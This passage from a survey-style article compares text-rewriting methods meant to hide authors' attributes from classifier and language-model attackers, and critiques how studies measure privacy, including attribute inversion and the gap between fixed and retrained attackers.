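The trained systems failed on VerbMobil, where they had 5,000 training utterances. The cross-aligned autoencoder lowered the attacker's score to 49.71, and the grammar classifier accepted 93.70% of its output, but that output shared almost no words with the original utterances. Round-trip translation lowered the attacker's F1 by 3.5 to 9.7 points. Adelani and colleagues wrote that it kept over 86% of the utility. This is true for four of the languages, but it kept 84% for Spanish and 76% for Japanese.

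Translation compares less favourably on Yelp, where all five trained systems brought the attacker's score closer to 50 than any of the six round trips did. The system of He and colleagues brought it to 50.43 with a sentiment F1 of 82.99, while the Chinese round trip left it at 72.85 with a sentiment F1 of 92.22. An author who cares more about hiding her gender than about an accurate star rating might prefer the trained system, at least against this attacker.

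The complaint about a "very poorly run" hotel illustrates the lower sentiment scores. The systems were meant to change gender, but the system of Lample and colleagues turned the complaint into praise, the cross-aligned autoencoder called the hotel "definitely very good", and Tag and Generate wrote "gorgeous run". The round-trip translations kept the complaint, with "poorly operated" through German, "poorly managed" through Japanese and "This hotel looks terrible" through Chinese.

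Three raters scored 100 Yelp sentences from each of four methods on scales of 1 to 5.

| Method | Content kept | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Via Chinese | 4.19 | 4.78 |
| Via Japanese | 4.16 | 4.76 |
| He and colleagues | 3.42 | 4.25 |
| Tag and Generate | 2.89 | 3.42 |

The raters were volunteers from the researchers' laboratory, including some of the paper's authors. They agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the gap between translation and Tag and Generate is wide. But raters who had designed the comparison could often have guessed which sentences came from a translator, so the exact figures are less reliable than the ranking.

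### Reading a score of 14

Adelani and colleagues measured privacy by how far the attacker's F1 fell, so the French-pivot system looks best on the tweets, with an attacker F1 of 13.99. A score that far below 50 suggests that the system inverted the attribute. An attacker who reversed every answer would score about 86, close to the 88.79 on untouched tweets.

How close depends on a detail that neither the paper nor its appendix gives. An F1 score belongs to one group, so a single figure for two groups normally comes from an average. Suppose it is the plain average over two equally large groups, and the attacker labels a share p of one group correctly and a share q of the other. With d = p − q, the average is

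M = (2(p + q) − d²) / (4 − d²).

For a fixed M, the attacker's accuracy is lowest when p = q, where it equals M. For M below one third, it is highest when p or q is zero, where it equals M / (1 − M). An M of 0.1399 therefore means an accuracy between 14.0% and 16.3%, so an attacker who reversed every answer would be right between 83.7% and 86.0% of the time. For the system of Lample and colleagues, reversing the answers would give an accuracy between 77.9% and 81.9%.

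Scores in the thirties and forties are harder to interpret, because an attacker who gives the same answer for every tweet gets an average F1 of 33.3 and is right half the time. The 35.37 for the cross-aligned autoencoder could mean partial inversion, or that nearly every output looked like the same dialect. Inversion is the more likely explanation for the 13.99, because the systems learn to move each text to the opposite label. But if the paper reports the F1 of only one group, the attacker might have assigned almost every tweet to the other group and been right about 54% of the time.

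Ranking the methods by how far the attacker's score is from 50 treats an attacker that is reliably wrong the same as one that is reliably right. Adelani and colleagues did not rank the methods this way, but their figures for the tweets make it possible.

| Method, on DIAL | Attacker's F1 | Distance from 50 | Rank by lowest F1 | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French pivot | 13.99 | 36.01 | 1 | 11 |
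| Lample and colleagues | 18.11 | 31.89 | 2 | 10 |
| He and colleagues | 28.13 | 21.87 | 3 | 5 |
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 35.37 | 14.63 | 4 | 2 |
| Tag and Generate | 44.34 | 5.66 | 5 | 1 |
| Via Chinese | 66.65 | 16.65 | 6 | 3 |
| Via Spanish | 69.44 | 19.44 | 7 | 4 |
| Via Japanese | 73.77 | 23.77 | 8 | 6 |
| Via French | 77.72 | 27.72 | 9 | 7 |
| Via Russian | 78.81 | 28.81 | 10 | 8 |
| Via German | 81.37 | 31.37 | 11 | 9 |

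Ranking by distance from 50 reverses the order of the five trained systems on tweets, and the French-pivot system goes from best to worst. Its distance is close to the 38.79 of untouched tweets, so its rewriting destroyed most of the text and gave almost no protection from an attacker who reverses the answers. The change is smaller on Yelp, where Tag and Generate drops from first to third, behind the system of He and colleagues and the French pivot, and all the round trips still rank below the trained systems. The order stays the same on VerbMobil because no score is far below 50.

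Even at a distance of zero, an attacker who retrains on rewritten texts may do better.

### An average that favours untouched text

To compare the methods overall, Adelani and colleagues averaged four numbers: 100 minus the attacker's F1, the utility F1, METEOR and the share of grammatical outputs. They concluded that round-trip translation often scored better than the trained systems.

On the same average, unchanged text scores higher than every rewriting method. Untouched tweets score 58.69, and the best method, the Chinese round trip, scores 53.40. On Yelp, untouched reviews score 73.95, and the best method, the German round trip, scores 63.58. For VerbMobil, the paper reports 49.78 for untouched text, which is lower than the Chinese round trip's 51.33. But the reported figure doesn't match the formula. The four components are 27.76, 59.73, 100 and 61.08, which average 62.14, so untouched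 text scores highest there too.

The original tweets averaged 58.69 across the four measures, while the versions translated through Chinese averaged 53.40. The originals scored higher because METEOR compares a rewrite with the original, so the original always gets 100. Translation through Chinese gained 22.14 points on privacy and 32.55 on grammar, but lost 3.45 on sentiment and 72.39 on METEOR. That is a net loss of 21.15 points, or 5.29 when averaged over the four measures. Any program that has to remove an author's wording will lose points on METEOR.

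The average also rewards a system when the attacker's guesses are mostly wrong, even though reversing those guesses would reveal the attribute. The French-pivot system receives 86.01 for privacy on the tweets, the highest of any method. One could replace this component with 100 − 2|F1 − 50|, which is 100 when the attacker scores 50 and zero when the attacker is always right or always wrong. The French pivot's average then falls from 38.95 to 24.4, while the Chinese round trip gets 61.7 and the untouched text 61.5, practically a tie. Rescaling one of the four components in this reasonable way is enough to remove the untouched text's lead.

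Other researchers compare each rewrite with the original text. *A Collocation-based Method for Addressing Challenges in Word-level Metric Differential Privacy* (2024), a paper on adding calibrated randomness to word choice, uses a "relative gain":

RG = U′/U − P′/P,

where U and P are the utility score and the attacker's score on the original text, and U′ and P′ are the same scores after rewriting. Untouched text gets zero, as it should. But on the tweets from Adelani and colleagues, the system of Lample and colleagues would have the highest gain, 0.66, compared with 0.20 for the Chinese round trip. If the attacker may reverse the answers, its gain becomes −0.06, and Tag and Generate leads with 0.30. Relative gain also ignores fluency, and the grammar classifier accepted only 23% of the tweets that Tag and Generate produced.

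Averages over a whole test set have another weakness, which *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (2020) demonstrated with a deliberately useless system. The system returned some inputs unchanged and replaced the rest with random sentences in the wanted style. The copies scored high for meaning and the random sentences scored high for style, so the system beat the best real systems on the averaged measure. The paper proposed combining the scores for each sentence before averaging. The useless system then did extremely badly, because no single output had both the original meaning and the wanted style.

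This repair suits style transfer better than privacy, because no single rewritten sentence can show that a trait is hidden.

A minimum level of usefulness is easier to interpret than any of these combinations, but the choice of minimum is also somewhat arbitrary. Among methods that keep a sentiment F1 of at least 70 on the tweets, round-trip translation through Chinese hides dialect best. If the minimum is 69, Tag and Generate hides it best.

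### Changing only the words that give the author away

In *IDT*, whose journal version appeared in 2025, Faustini, Tonni and colleagues designed the rewriting to keep text useful. Marker deletion targets only the words that reveal the attribute, while their program also identifies the words a second task needs and leaves them unchanged. They mainly compare it with the adversarial round trip of Xu, who is also a co-author of *IDT*.

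The program trains two auxiliary classifiers, one for the private attribute and one for the utility task, on texts that the attacker's classifiers were not trained on. For a new text, it computes how much each word contributed to each classifier's prediction. It selects words that count towards the private attribute but not towards the utility label, and looks up similar words in a table of embeddings. It then tries random replacements of the same part of speech, starting with one word and working up. Finally, it picks the text that the auxiliary privacy classifier misclassifies with the most confidence.

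One customer wrote about "the flowers my sister received", which arrived "in lovely condition". The attacker rated the review 97% likely to be by a woman. After the program changed "sister" to "wife" and "lovely" to "lush", the attacker rated it 99% likely to be by a man.

Faustini and colleagues tested five attributes. Three were the country, gender and age group of people who wrote reviews on Trustpilot, a consumer review site. The utility task for these reviews was to tell bad, mixed and good ratings apart. In TOEFL11, a collection of English essays by learners, the private attribute was the writer's native language, out of 11, and the utility label was the essay topic, out of 8. For sentences from Shakespeare, the attribute was whether the style was old or modern, and the utility label was which of 17 plays the sentence came from.

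A rewrite counted as a success if the attacker's prediction became wrong while the utility classifier's prediction stayed the same. The comparison included ordinary and adversarial round-trip translation through French, three programs that attack classifiers by altering words or letters, three tools that remove or disguise personal information, and a small ChatGPT model that rewrote the text. Because Xu and colleagues' code was unavailable, the researchers rebuilt the adversarial translation system with newer pre-trained models.

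By the published rates, *IDT* was best on all three Trustpilot attributes and on Shakespeare. On native language, four methods beat its 44.9%, including the adversarial round trip (51.8%) and the ChatGPT rewriter (80.1%). However, each rate covers only the texts that the method managed to rewrite, and *IDT* rewrote fewer than most of the others. The appendix lists the numbers needed to calculate the success rate over all the texts that the attacker and the utility classifier had originally labelled correctly. The table gives this rate for *IDT*, the adversarial round trip and TextFooler, which swaps words for similar ones and ignores the utility task.

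| Private attribute (number of labels) | Texts | *IDT*: published | *IDT*: all texts | TextFooler: published | TextFooler: all texts | Adversarial round trip: published | Adversarial round trip: all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country (5) | 508 | 61.7% | 21.9% | 44.3% | 34.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Gender (2) | 3,509 | 45.4% | 11.9% | 32.3% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Age group (2) | 3,766 | 43.5% | 8.6% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 15.6% | 15.5% |
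| Native language (11) | 5,097 | 44.9% | 18.9% | 42.9% | 27.7% | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Shakespeare's style (2) | 1,312 | 68.1% | 16.6% | 46.3% | 31.2% | 27.6% | 21.2% |

For gender, *IDT* produced a rewrite for 922 of 3,509 reviews, and 419 of those rewrites fooled the attacker without changing the rating. TextFooler achieved this on 1,005 reviews. Over all texts, *IDT* does worse than TextFooler on every attribute and worse than the adversarial round trip on most of them. The published rates can help a user judge how far to trust a rewrite once the program offers one, but with *IDT*, three out of four people who wanted to hide their gender would have received no rewrite.

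The success criterion rewards inversion whenever the attribute has two values. On Shakespeare's style, the attacker was right about only 22.5% of the rewritten sentences, so reversing its answers would make it right about 77.5% of them. On gender and age, its accuracy on the rewritten texts was 54.4% and 56.1%, much closer to what hiding requires. A program that scored better on the criterion would have pushed these figures towards zero and made privacy worse. As with the five Bible versions, inversion matters much less when the attribute has more values, such as five countries or eleven native languages.

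How well the disguise worked depended partly on the attacker's design. *IDT*'s auxiliary classifiers were the same type of model as the attacker, a compact version of the language model RoBERTa. When Faustini and colleagues replaced the attacker with a compact GPT-2, the disguise's success rate fell from 45.4% to 26.2% for gender and from 61.7% to 39.5% for country, but only from 44.9% to 42.1% for native language.

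They also measured the second classifier's contribution by letting the program change words that matter to the utility task. On Trustpilot, the ratings were preserved almost as often as before, which is unsurprising because the sentiment of reviews is usually obvious. Protecting these words helped more on Shakespeare, where the utility task is harder. Without that protection, the share of sentences still assigned to the right play fell from 85.3% to 75.7%, and the success rate by 13.4 points.

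Paid annotators identified the topic or sentiment of the rewritten sentences about as well as that of the originals. On the essays, they were correct for 95.3% of *IDT*'s rewrites and 93.3% of the originals, and on Trustpilot for 96.1% and 100%. This test used only sentences that every compared method had rewritten successfully, so it is weak evidence about harder ones. The annotators also rated grammar and fluency on a scale of 1 to 5, and those ratings were not limited to such sentences.

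| Text | Essays by learners | Trustpilot reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.91 | 4.16 |
| Adversarial round trip | 3.98 | 4.26 |
| TextFooler | 3.59 | 3.84 |
| *IDT* | 3.36 | 3.80 |

The round trip scored above the originals, possibly because the translator corrected the writers' mistakes, while *IDT* came last on both.

The study did not ask annotators whether the rewrites were true. *IDT* changed about 5% of the words in the gender reviews, and the round trip changed about two thirds, but changing a single word can make a review false. The rewritten review about the flowers mentioned a wife who did not exist, yet its BERTScore similarity to the original was 0.989. Another customer's order "for my cats" became an order "for my dudes", with a score of 0.988. A third customer had praised a company called Parcel Hero, which became "parcel entertainer". Faustini and colleagues suggest that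 a rule against changing names could prevent errors like the last one. They argue that someone who wants to conceal their gender might accept a change like the one in the flower review.

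## Attackers who know that the text was rewritten

Adelani and colleagues used a fixed BERT attacker, and a fixed attacker can miss information that is still in the text in a new form.

Suppose 30% of women's reviews and 10% of men's contain the word "gorgeous", and a program replaces it everywhere with "splendid", which hardly anyone used before. An attacker who learned to infer the author's gender from "gorgeous" no longer finds the word. But "splendid" now appears in 30% of the women's reviews and 10% of the men's, so an attacker who learns from rewritten samples does as well as before. If the program is public, the attacker can easily make these samples by running texts by authors of known gender through it, then train a new classifier on the output.

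A program that follows a fixed rule and turns different texts into different outputs removes no information. To remove any, it has to turn different texts into the same output or choose at random. This fits the result for ParChoice, whose protection mostly disappeared when the attacker was retrained, unless ParChoice picked its paraphrases at random.

### Training on rewritten text

Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022), in *A Girl Has A Name, And It’s*, measured how much accuracy an attacker regains. They used blog posts by 15 authors, with 80 posts per author for training and 20 for testing. The attacker was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, with features such as letter frequencies, function words and parts of speech. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

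They tested two rewriting programs, DS-PAN and a version of Mutant-X. DS-PAN simplifies sentences by rule, for example by expanding contractions and deleting text in parentheses. This version of Mutant-X checks its word swaps against a classifier of the same design as the attacker's.

| Attacker trained on | Original posts | DS-PAN output | Mutant-X output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
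| DS-PAN output | 57.3% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| Mutant-X output | 72.0% | 48.5% | 75.7% |
| Output of both programs | 68.3% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Output of both, and original posts | 66.3% | 61.2% | 68.8% |

Retraining the attacker on Mutant-X's output removed almost all of the method's protection. The attacker was right 75.7% of the time, one point less than on the original posts. DS-PAN kept an advantage of about eight points, but it also changed the texts more (its average METEOR score was 0.38, against 0.46 for Mutant-X).

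The attacker doesn't need to know which program the author used. Training on a mixture of original posts and both programs' output gave 61.2% and 68.8% accuracy on the two kinds of rewritten text, but lowered accuracy on original posts by ten points. Training on only the wrong program's output is less reliable. It helped against Mutant-X but did slightly worse than no retraining against DS-PAN (48.5% against 50.7%), although Zhai and colleagues conclude that obfuscated training texts always tend to help. An author with a program that nobody else has is therefore safer, at least for a while. Zhai and colleagues also assume that the attacker has a list of possible authors and many posts by each.

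### Being seen to hide

An attacker who can tell which texts were rewritten can send each text to the right classifier. Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020), in *A Girl Has A Name*, tested how easily an attacker can detect rewriting by DS-PAN, Mutant-X and a program that moves a text's punctuation and sentence length towards the average. They reasoned that automatic changes make a text less smooth, with more words that are unlikely in context according to a language model.

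Mahmood and colleagues' detectors ran BERT or GPT-2 over a document, recorded the probability or rank of each word, and passed a summary of these values to a classifier. The summary was either the share of words in each probability range or a plot of the sorted values, which an image-recognition network then processed. Combining the options gave 160 detectors. They were trained on documents by some authors and tested on documents by others, and between 10% and 15% of the test documents were rewritten.

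The best detector reached an F1 of 0.92 on mostly academic essays and 0.77 on blogs. On the subsets of rewritten documents that had fooled an authorship classifier, the figures were 0.95 and 0.83. The average of the four is 0.87, whereas flagging every document would score about 0.2. The 0.87 is somewhat optimistic, because it takes the best of 160 detectors separately for each dataset, and half of the detectors averaged below about 0.72. The average error rate was 7% for DS-PAN and 72% for Mutant-X, so DS-PAN was much easier to detect. However, DS-PAN held up better against retraining, so neither program was safe against both detection and retraining.

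An attacker who detects that a text was rewritten learns something about its author, even without identifying them. Suppose an employer with 200 staff receives an anonymous complaint that was clearly rewritten by a program, and four of the staff have that program on their work computers. The employer can cut the list of suspects from 200 to four without any analysis of style.

A detector's flag is much weaker evidence in a large population. On the blogs, the best detector found 71% of the rewritten posts and wrongly flagged roughly 2% of the originals. If one post in 1,000 were rewritten, only about 4% of the flagged posts would be rewritten ones. An author is therefore easier to expose among a few suspects than on a large website, and is safer when more people use the same program.

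### A simple baseline and a different test of content

Mutant-X looks weaker still when the attacker uses a different classifier from the one it was built to fool. Altakrori, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *A Multifaceted Framework to Evaluate Evasion, Content Preservation, and Misattribution*, compared it with the search program A\*, a program that uses BERT to replace random words, and round-trip translation. Earlier studies that dismissed translation as a weak baseline had used older statistical translators, whereas Altakrori and colleagues used a neural one from Facebook that translates directly between many languages.

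Their attacker replaced all but the most common words with asterisks, to make it rely on style instead of topic. They did not retrain it on rewritten text. Random guessing among ten candidate authors would be right about 10% of the time.

| Text | Attacker, essays | Attacker, news articles | BLEU | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.6% | 67.3% | 0.981 | 0.678 |
| A\* | 71.1% | 64.0% | 0.766 | 0.582 |
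| Round-trip translation | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.312 | 0.620 |
| Word replacement by BERT | 78.4% | 67.3% | 0.593 | 0.599 |
| Mutant-X | 73.6% | 66.7% | 0.746 | 0.555 |

Translation protected authors best on the essays. No method protected them much on the news articles, where the best one caused about five more of the 150 documents to be misattributed.

The last two columns compare content scores on a sample of sentences from the essays. The question-answering score comes from a program that generates questions from the original text and checks whether the rewritten text still gives the same answers. Translation ranks last by a wide margin on BLEU but first on question answering. Mutant-X ranks second on BLEU and last on question answering.

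For example, BERT turned "They are generally expensive" into "They are not expensive", which reverses the claim while keeping almost every word. Translation turned "Zimbabwe lost over two thirds of their physicians" into a sentence about "more than two-thirds of its doctors", which keeps the facts despite the different wording. Translation makes mistakes too (a "modest stipend" became a "modest stock exchange"), each method's score comes from only about 42 sentences, and no human judges checked the ranking. Still, the result undermines any comparison that relies on word overlap alone, including part of the average that Adelani and colleagues used.

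Altakrori and colleagues also examined whom the attacker names when it is wrong, because a rewriting program that imitates another candidate can get that person accused. They measured the entropy of the attacker's probabilities over the candidates, which is highest when the attacker finds all of them equally likely. Translation raised the entropy in all four of their test settings, which suggests that it produces a generic style that doesn't resemble any particular candidate's. But the attacker had not been trained on translated text, and retraining might lower the entropy.

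The effect of A\* depended heavily on which features the attacker used. With five candidate authors, A\* lowered the score of an attacker that used general style statistics from 81.2% to 51.3%, but an attacker that counted short sequences of letters stayed at 91.5%. The second attacker is more useful for designing a test, because a real attacker would choose its features.

### What differential privacy promises

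Some rewriting programs come with a mathematical guarantee, which might seem to make testing against attackers unnecessary. A randomized program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two inputs c and c′ and any output v,

Pr[M(c) = v] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(c′) = v].

When ε is small, any given output is almost as likely for one input as for another, so an observer learns little about the input from it. If the guarantee covers the whole text, it also limits what the observer learns about an attribute. For example, seeing the output can change the odds that a woman wrote the text by a factor of at most e^ε. This factor may be enormous, so the guarantee does not ensure that the attribute is hidden.

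In *DP-MLM* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues, 2024), ε applies to one token, which is a word or part of a word. The program masks each token in turn, has a language model score every possible replacement, and picks one at random. A smaller ε makes the choice more random. The ε values add up over the text, so with ε = 10, the smallest value in the main tests, a 50-token review has a total ε of 500. The probability of the same output can then differ by a factor of up to e⁵⁰⁰ between two original texts, which rules out nothing in practice. The program also leaves common words such as "the" unchanged, and the guarantee cannot cover them. According to *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026), the same stated ε gives very different actual protection in different programs.

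Meisenbacher and colleagues measured the protection by running a fixed attacker and a retrained, adaptive one on the same rewritten texts. The attackers had to identify which of ten Yelp users wrote a review, and whether a man or a woman wrote a Trustpilot review. An appendix repeats the gender task with a rewriting variant that also adds and deletes words.

| ε per token | Author: fixed | Author: adaptive | Gender: fixed | Gender: adaptive | Gender, variant: fixed | Gender, variant: adaptive |
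|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 87.2 | 87.2 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| 10 | 13.7 | 62.4 | 59.7 | 58.5 | – | – |
| 25 | 30.9 | 61.1 | 61.3 | 61.9 | 41.4 | 60.9 |
| 50 | 47.2 | 73.9 | 68.6 | 66.7 | 35.6 | 68.6 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 71.9 | 70.3 | 65.1 | 34.7 | 66.4 |
| 250 | 50.8 | 74.1 | 70.9 | 66.3 | – | – |

At ε = 10, the adaptive attacker scored 62.4 on authorship, while the fixed attacker scored close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten equally common authors. A test with only the fixed attacker would therefore make the program look almost perfect. The common words that the program left unchanged may explain part of the difference, because their frequencies are among the oldest clues to authorship.

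On gender, the two attackers differ little in the main test. In the variant, the fixed attacker scores between 33 and 42 across all the settings and the adaptive one between 61 and 69, but the fixed attacker's low scores are not evidence of protection. The scores appear to equal plain accuracy, and always guessing "man" would score about 58. A fixed attacker at 34.7 is therefore wrong far more often than chance would explain, and reversing its answers would give 65.3, close to the adaptive attacker's 66.4. A program that replaces words at random, without information about who wrote them, should not make women sound like men. Swapped labels in the scoring would produce this pattern, although that explanation is a guess.

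In the main test, at ε = 50, the adaptive attacker kept about three quarters of its advantage over chance in guessing gender from the rewritten reviews, and the sentiment classifier kept about the same share of its own advantage. At ε = 10, the attacker did almost no better than chance, but the sentiment classifier kept only about a fifth of its advantage.

A year later, *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2025) repeated the comparison with a program that replaces each sentence with one that a language model writes to fit the gap. The best-known form of the problem reappeared when no randomness was added. On the Yelp authors, one version of the program lowered the fixed attacker's score from 96.3 to 24.9, but the adaptive attacker scored 70.8. On gender, the score fell from 72.5 to 60.2 for the fixed attacker and to 65.5 for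 the adaptive one. The gender scores suggest that the fixed attacker kept about 14% of the original advantage over guessing, and the adaptive one about half.

Retraining does not always help the attacker. When a program paraphrased the texts with heavy randomness, the adaptive attacker scored 19.0 on the Yelp authors, compared with 17.6 for always guessing the most frequent author. But the sentiment classifier did no better on these texts than always predicting "positive".

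### A test for style transfer systems

These results suggest that a privacy test should train the attacker on text from the same rewriting system, report the attacker's score beside the score for guessing, run a second task on the same texts, and include attackers whose design the system never trained against.

An attacker can train a new classifier on the published sentences of a system that separates content from style in a latent vector. The discriminator tables show how much a new classifier can find after the built-in one fails. Retraining also handles attribute inversion in systems that translate between styles, because the new classifier learns that male-sounding reviews come from women. For round-trip translation, the attacker needs training samples that went through the same translator and the same intermediate language. For systems that replace markers, the attacker needs samples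 that contain the replacements, since each replacement may have become a marker itself.

The clearest example of the fourth requirement comes from work on gender. *Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild* (Emmery, Kádár and Chrupała, 2021) replaced revealing words in collections of up to 100 tweets, guided by a simple classifier trained on other people's tweets. The most effective method lowered the accuracy of an attacker with the same design but different training data from 88.5% to 12.0%, where guessing would be right 55% of the time. An attacker of another design fell from 94.0% to 42.0%. The first result is almost complete inversion, and the second is much closer to hiding the author's gender. Both attackers were tested on the same rewritten texts, so using either one alone would have given a misleading picture. Human raters recognised 62% of the altered passages as altered and wrongly suspected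 11% of the originals.

| Study | Attacker trained on rewritten text | Attacker's score set against chance | Second task on the same texts | Several kinds of attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelani and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Emmery and colleagues, 2021 | No | Yes | No, only similarity scores | Yes |
| Altakrori and colleagues | No | Only through entropy | No, only question answering | Yes |
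| Zhai and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, only METEOR | No |
| Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | No, only for sentiment | Yes | No |
| Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Yes, with an error | Yes | No |

None of them met all four. Mahmood and colleagues are missing because their detectors were meant to detect rewriting, not identify authors. The 2025 paper mistakenly takes 66.67 as the chance level for gender, although always guessing "man" scores 58.1. An attacker who scores 65.5 therefore counts as worse than guessing, which improves the program's rating.

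Newer papers cover more of the list. *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (2025) reports fixed and adaptive attackers side by side for gender and authorship. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) uses several attackers and divides each one's score by the score for guessing. But some papers still take their main results from the fixed attacker. *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting nine people's reviews lowered an attacker's F1 from 76.8 to 20.8. In a robustness check, an attacker trained on rewritten reviews reached 35. More than half of the reduction remained, so the rewriting still protected the reviewers, but less than the main table suggests.

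### From authors to attributes

Most of this evidence concerns named authors and programs that were not built for style transfer. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) notes that style transfer usually assumes a target style, whereas authorship obfuscation only has to make the writer harder to identify. This difference matters to an adaptive attacker, who has only one simple rule to learn if a system gives every text the opposite label, but has to find whatever the system failed to remove if it moves all writers towards the same style.

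Attackers can collect training data more easily when they want to infer an attribute than when they want to identify an author. Zhai and colleagues needed 80 posts by each suspect, but someone who wants to infer gender can run any labelled reviews through the program, whoever wrote them. But there is less to recover, because the attacker was only about 12 points better than guessing even on the original Trustpilot reviews. Retraining helped it against some programs but not others. The authorship results are therefore a good reason to distrust a fixed attacker's score for gender, but they don't show how large the error is.

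Rewriting the attacker's training texts with each of the five style transfer systems that Adelani and colleagues compared, then retraining BERT on them, would show how well each system protects against an attacker who knows that the text was rewritten. On the dialect tweets, the French-pivot system would probably lose most of its apparent protection, which seems to rest on attribute inversion. The outcome is harder to predict for the systems that scored near 50 on the Yelp reviews, because such a score could mean either that the clues to gender are gone or that BERT had not learned to recognize the new ones.

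## Language models as rewriters and as attackers

The systems in the 2021 comparison each learned from thousands of labelled texts, and they failed on the telephone conversations, where they had only 5,000. A general language model needs an instruction instead of labelled texts. Desai and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 4 Argon to make the style of peer reviews, short stories and Reddit comments less identifiable while keeping their meaning. Khan and colleagues built their rewriter on a model with only 3 billion parameters, which fits on an ordinary laptop, and gave it five sample texts by each author.

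A general model can also imitate particular people without being given a collection of their writing. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a Reddit username and the name of a forum, and asked for two comments in that user's style. They then asked the same model who had written each comment. The model had rated 166 usernames as familiar and recognised those users from real comments. For 74 of them, it named the intended user for at least one of the two imitations. The model was judging its own work, so this doesn't show that the imitations would fool a human reader.

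Fluency is no longer the obstacle either. The grammar classifier in the 2021 comparison accepted only 10.6% of the French-pivot system's tweets. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, had a language model rate the readability of rewrites by several other language models, and each of them averaged at least 0.98 out of 1 on their main test set. (A language model may favour the kind of prose that such models write, but the older systems' output was often not even grammatical.)

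### Clues that a change of style leaves alone

The attackers changed as well. BERT had to learn from labelled texts which patterns go with which group, whereas a general language model already knows a great deal about the world and can reason from what a text says. Take an invented post:

"omg sooo tired, third night shift on the maternity ward this week!!"

A system that makes the text formal might write "I am very tired after my third night shift on the maternity ward this week." This removes the signs of gender in the wording but keeps the mention of the maternity ward.

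Suppose the informal wording is three times as common among women as among men, and women make up 90% of the people who work nights on maternity wards. An attacker who starts with even odds and treats the two clues as independent gets odds of 3 × 9 = 27 to 1 from the original, a 96% probability that a woman wrote it. Changing the style lowers the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. Removing the ward and keeping the "omg" would have lowered them further, to 3 to 1, or 75%. No rewrite that keeps the ward can bring the probability below 90% here, because a text reveals at least as much about its author as its content does.

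Lermen and colleagues came close to testing an attacker who has only the content. Their agent tried to identify Hacker News users from descriptions that a language model had written of their posts, without names or links. The agent did not read the posts themselves, so it can have seen little of each user's wording. It identified 226 of 338 users correctly, got 25 wrong and gave no answer for the rest. All 338 had linked their LinkedIn pages in their public profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

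Knowing the field makes it much easier for a language model to identify who wrote a research paper, but hardly helps it identify who wrote a peer review. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only five keywords about each of 34 recent research papers and asked who works on the topic. It named one of the authors for 12% of the papers. It named one for 53% when given the title and abstract, and for 76% when given the full text and asked who wrote it. For peer reviews, the model named the reviewer 2.0% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28.4% of the time from the review itself.

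A review contains the reviewer's arguments as well as their style. When Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer of one economics paper, its explanation listed the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist argument about growth and happiness, and British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. Rewriting the style would remove only the spelling and syntax. The explanation may not match how the model reached its answer, but the clues are in the review for any reader to use.

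### An attacker in the loop

In 2025, Staab and colleagues published a method in which one language model plays the attacker and another rewrites the text. As Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh describe it, the attacker starts each round by guessing the author's attributes, giving a reason and a confidence for each guess. The rewriter receives these guesses and edits the text to remove what led to them. An evaluator then compares the new version with the original for readability and meaning. The rounds continue until the attacker can infer nothing more or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

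The post about the night shift might go through two rounds. In the first, the attacker guesses that the author is a woman, because of the maternity ward and the "omg", and that she is a midwife or nurse. The rewriter produces "Very tired after my third night shift on the ward this week." In the second, the attacker no longer guesses a gender but still infers a hospital job, so the rewriter changes the text to "Very tired after working nights this week." The final version is still true, but it omits the ward, the hospital and the number of shifts.

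This method hides attributes rather than transferring style, because nobody specifies a value that the text should express. It also changes subject matter, which marker lists and round-trip translation largely leave alone. But it protects only the attributes that the attacker is asked about, and the rewriting stops when that attacker fails. A stronger attacker, or one that has learned how the rewriter phrases things, may still succeed.

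Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, gave the rewriter more detailed feedback. Their system, TRACE, adds a list of the words a language model attends to most when it guesses the attribute, and a step-by-step account of how an attacker could reach the guess. They tested it on SynthPAI, a set of comments that language models wrote as invented people with known attributes. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, inferred 70.6% of the attributes from the original comments, 41.9% after the method by Staab and colleagues, and 33.9% after TRACE. A language model rated TRACE's rewrites as less useful in both comparisons, by 2 points out of 100 in one and 11 in the other.

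Yan and colleagues conclude that rewriting cannot fully protect attributes with few possible values. On another set of synthetic comments, TRACE reduced the accuracy of an attacker based on Llama 2 from 73.6% to 6.9% on location, but only from 79.3% to 52.8% on gender. Random guessing would get gender right half the time, so 52.8% means that the attacker could infer almost nothing. The 6.9% on location could still be well above chance, because there are many possible locations. The main score in these papers is an average over all the attributes, which hides this difference.

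### Training the rewriter on the attacker's guesses

The method by Staab and colleagues works best with a strong language model, and most people can use one only by sending their private text to a company. A system called SEAL avoids this by training a small model to copy the rewrites that GPT-4o produced in the loop. GRASP, a later system by Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, starts from the same 8-billion-parameter model and then trains it directly on an attacker's reactions.

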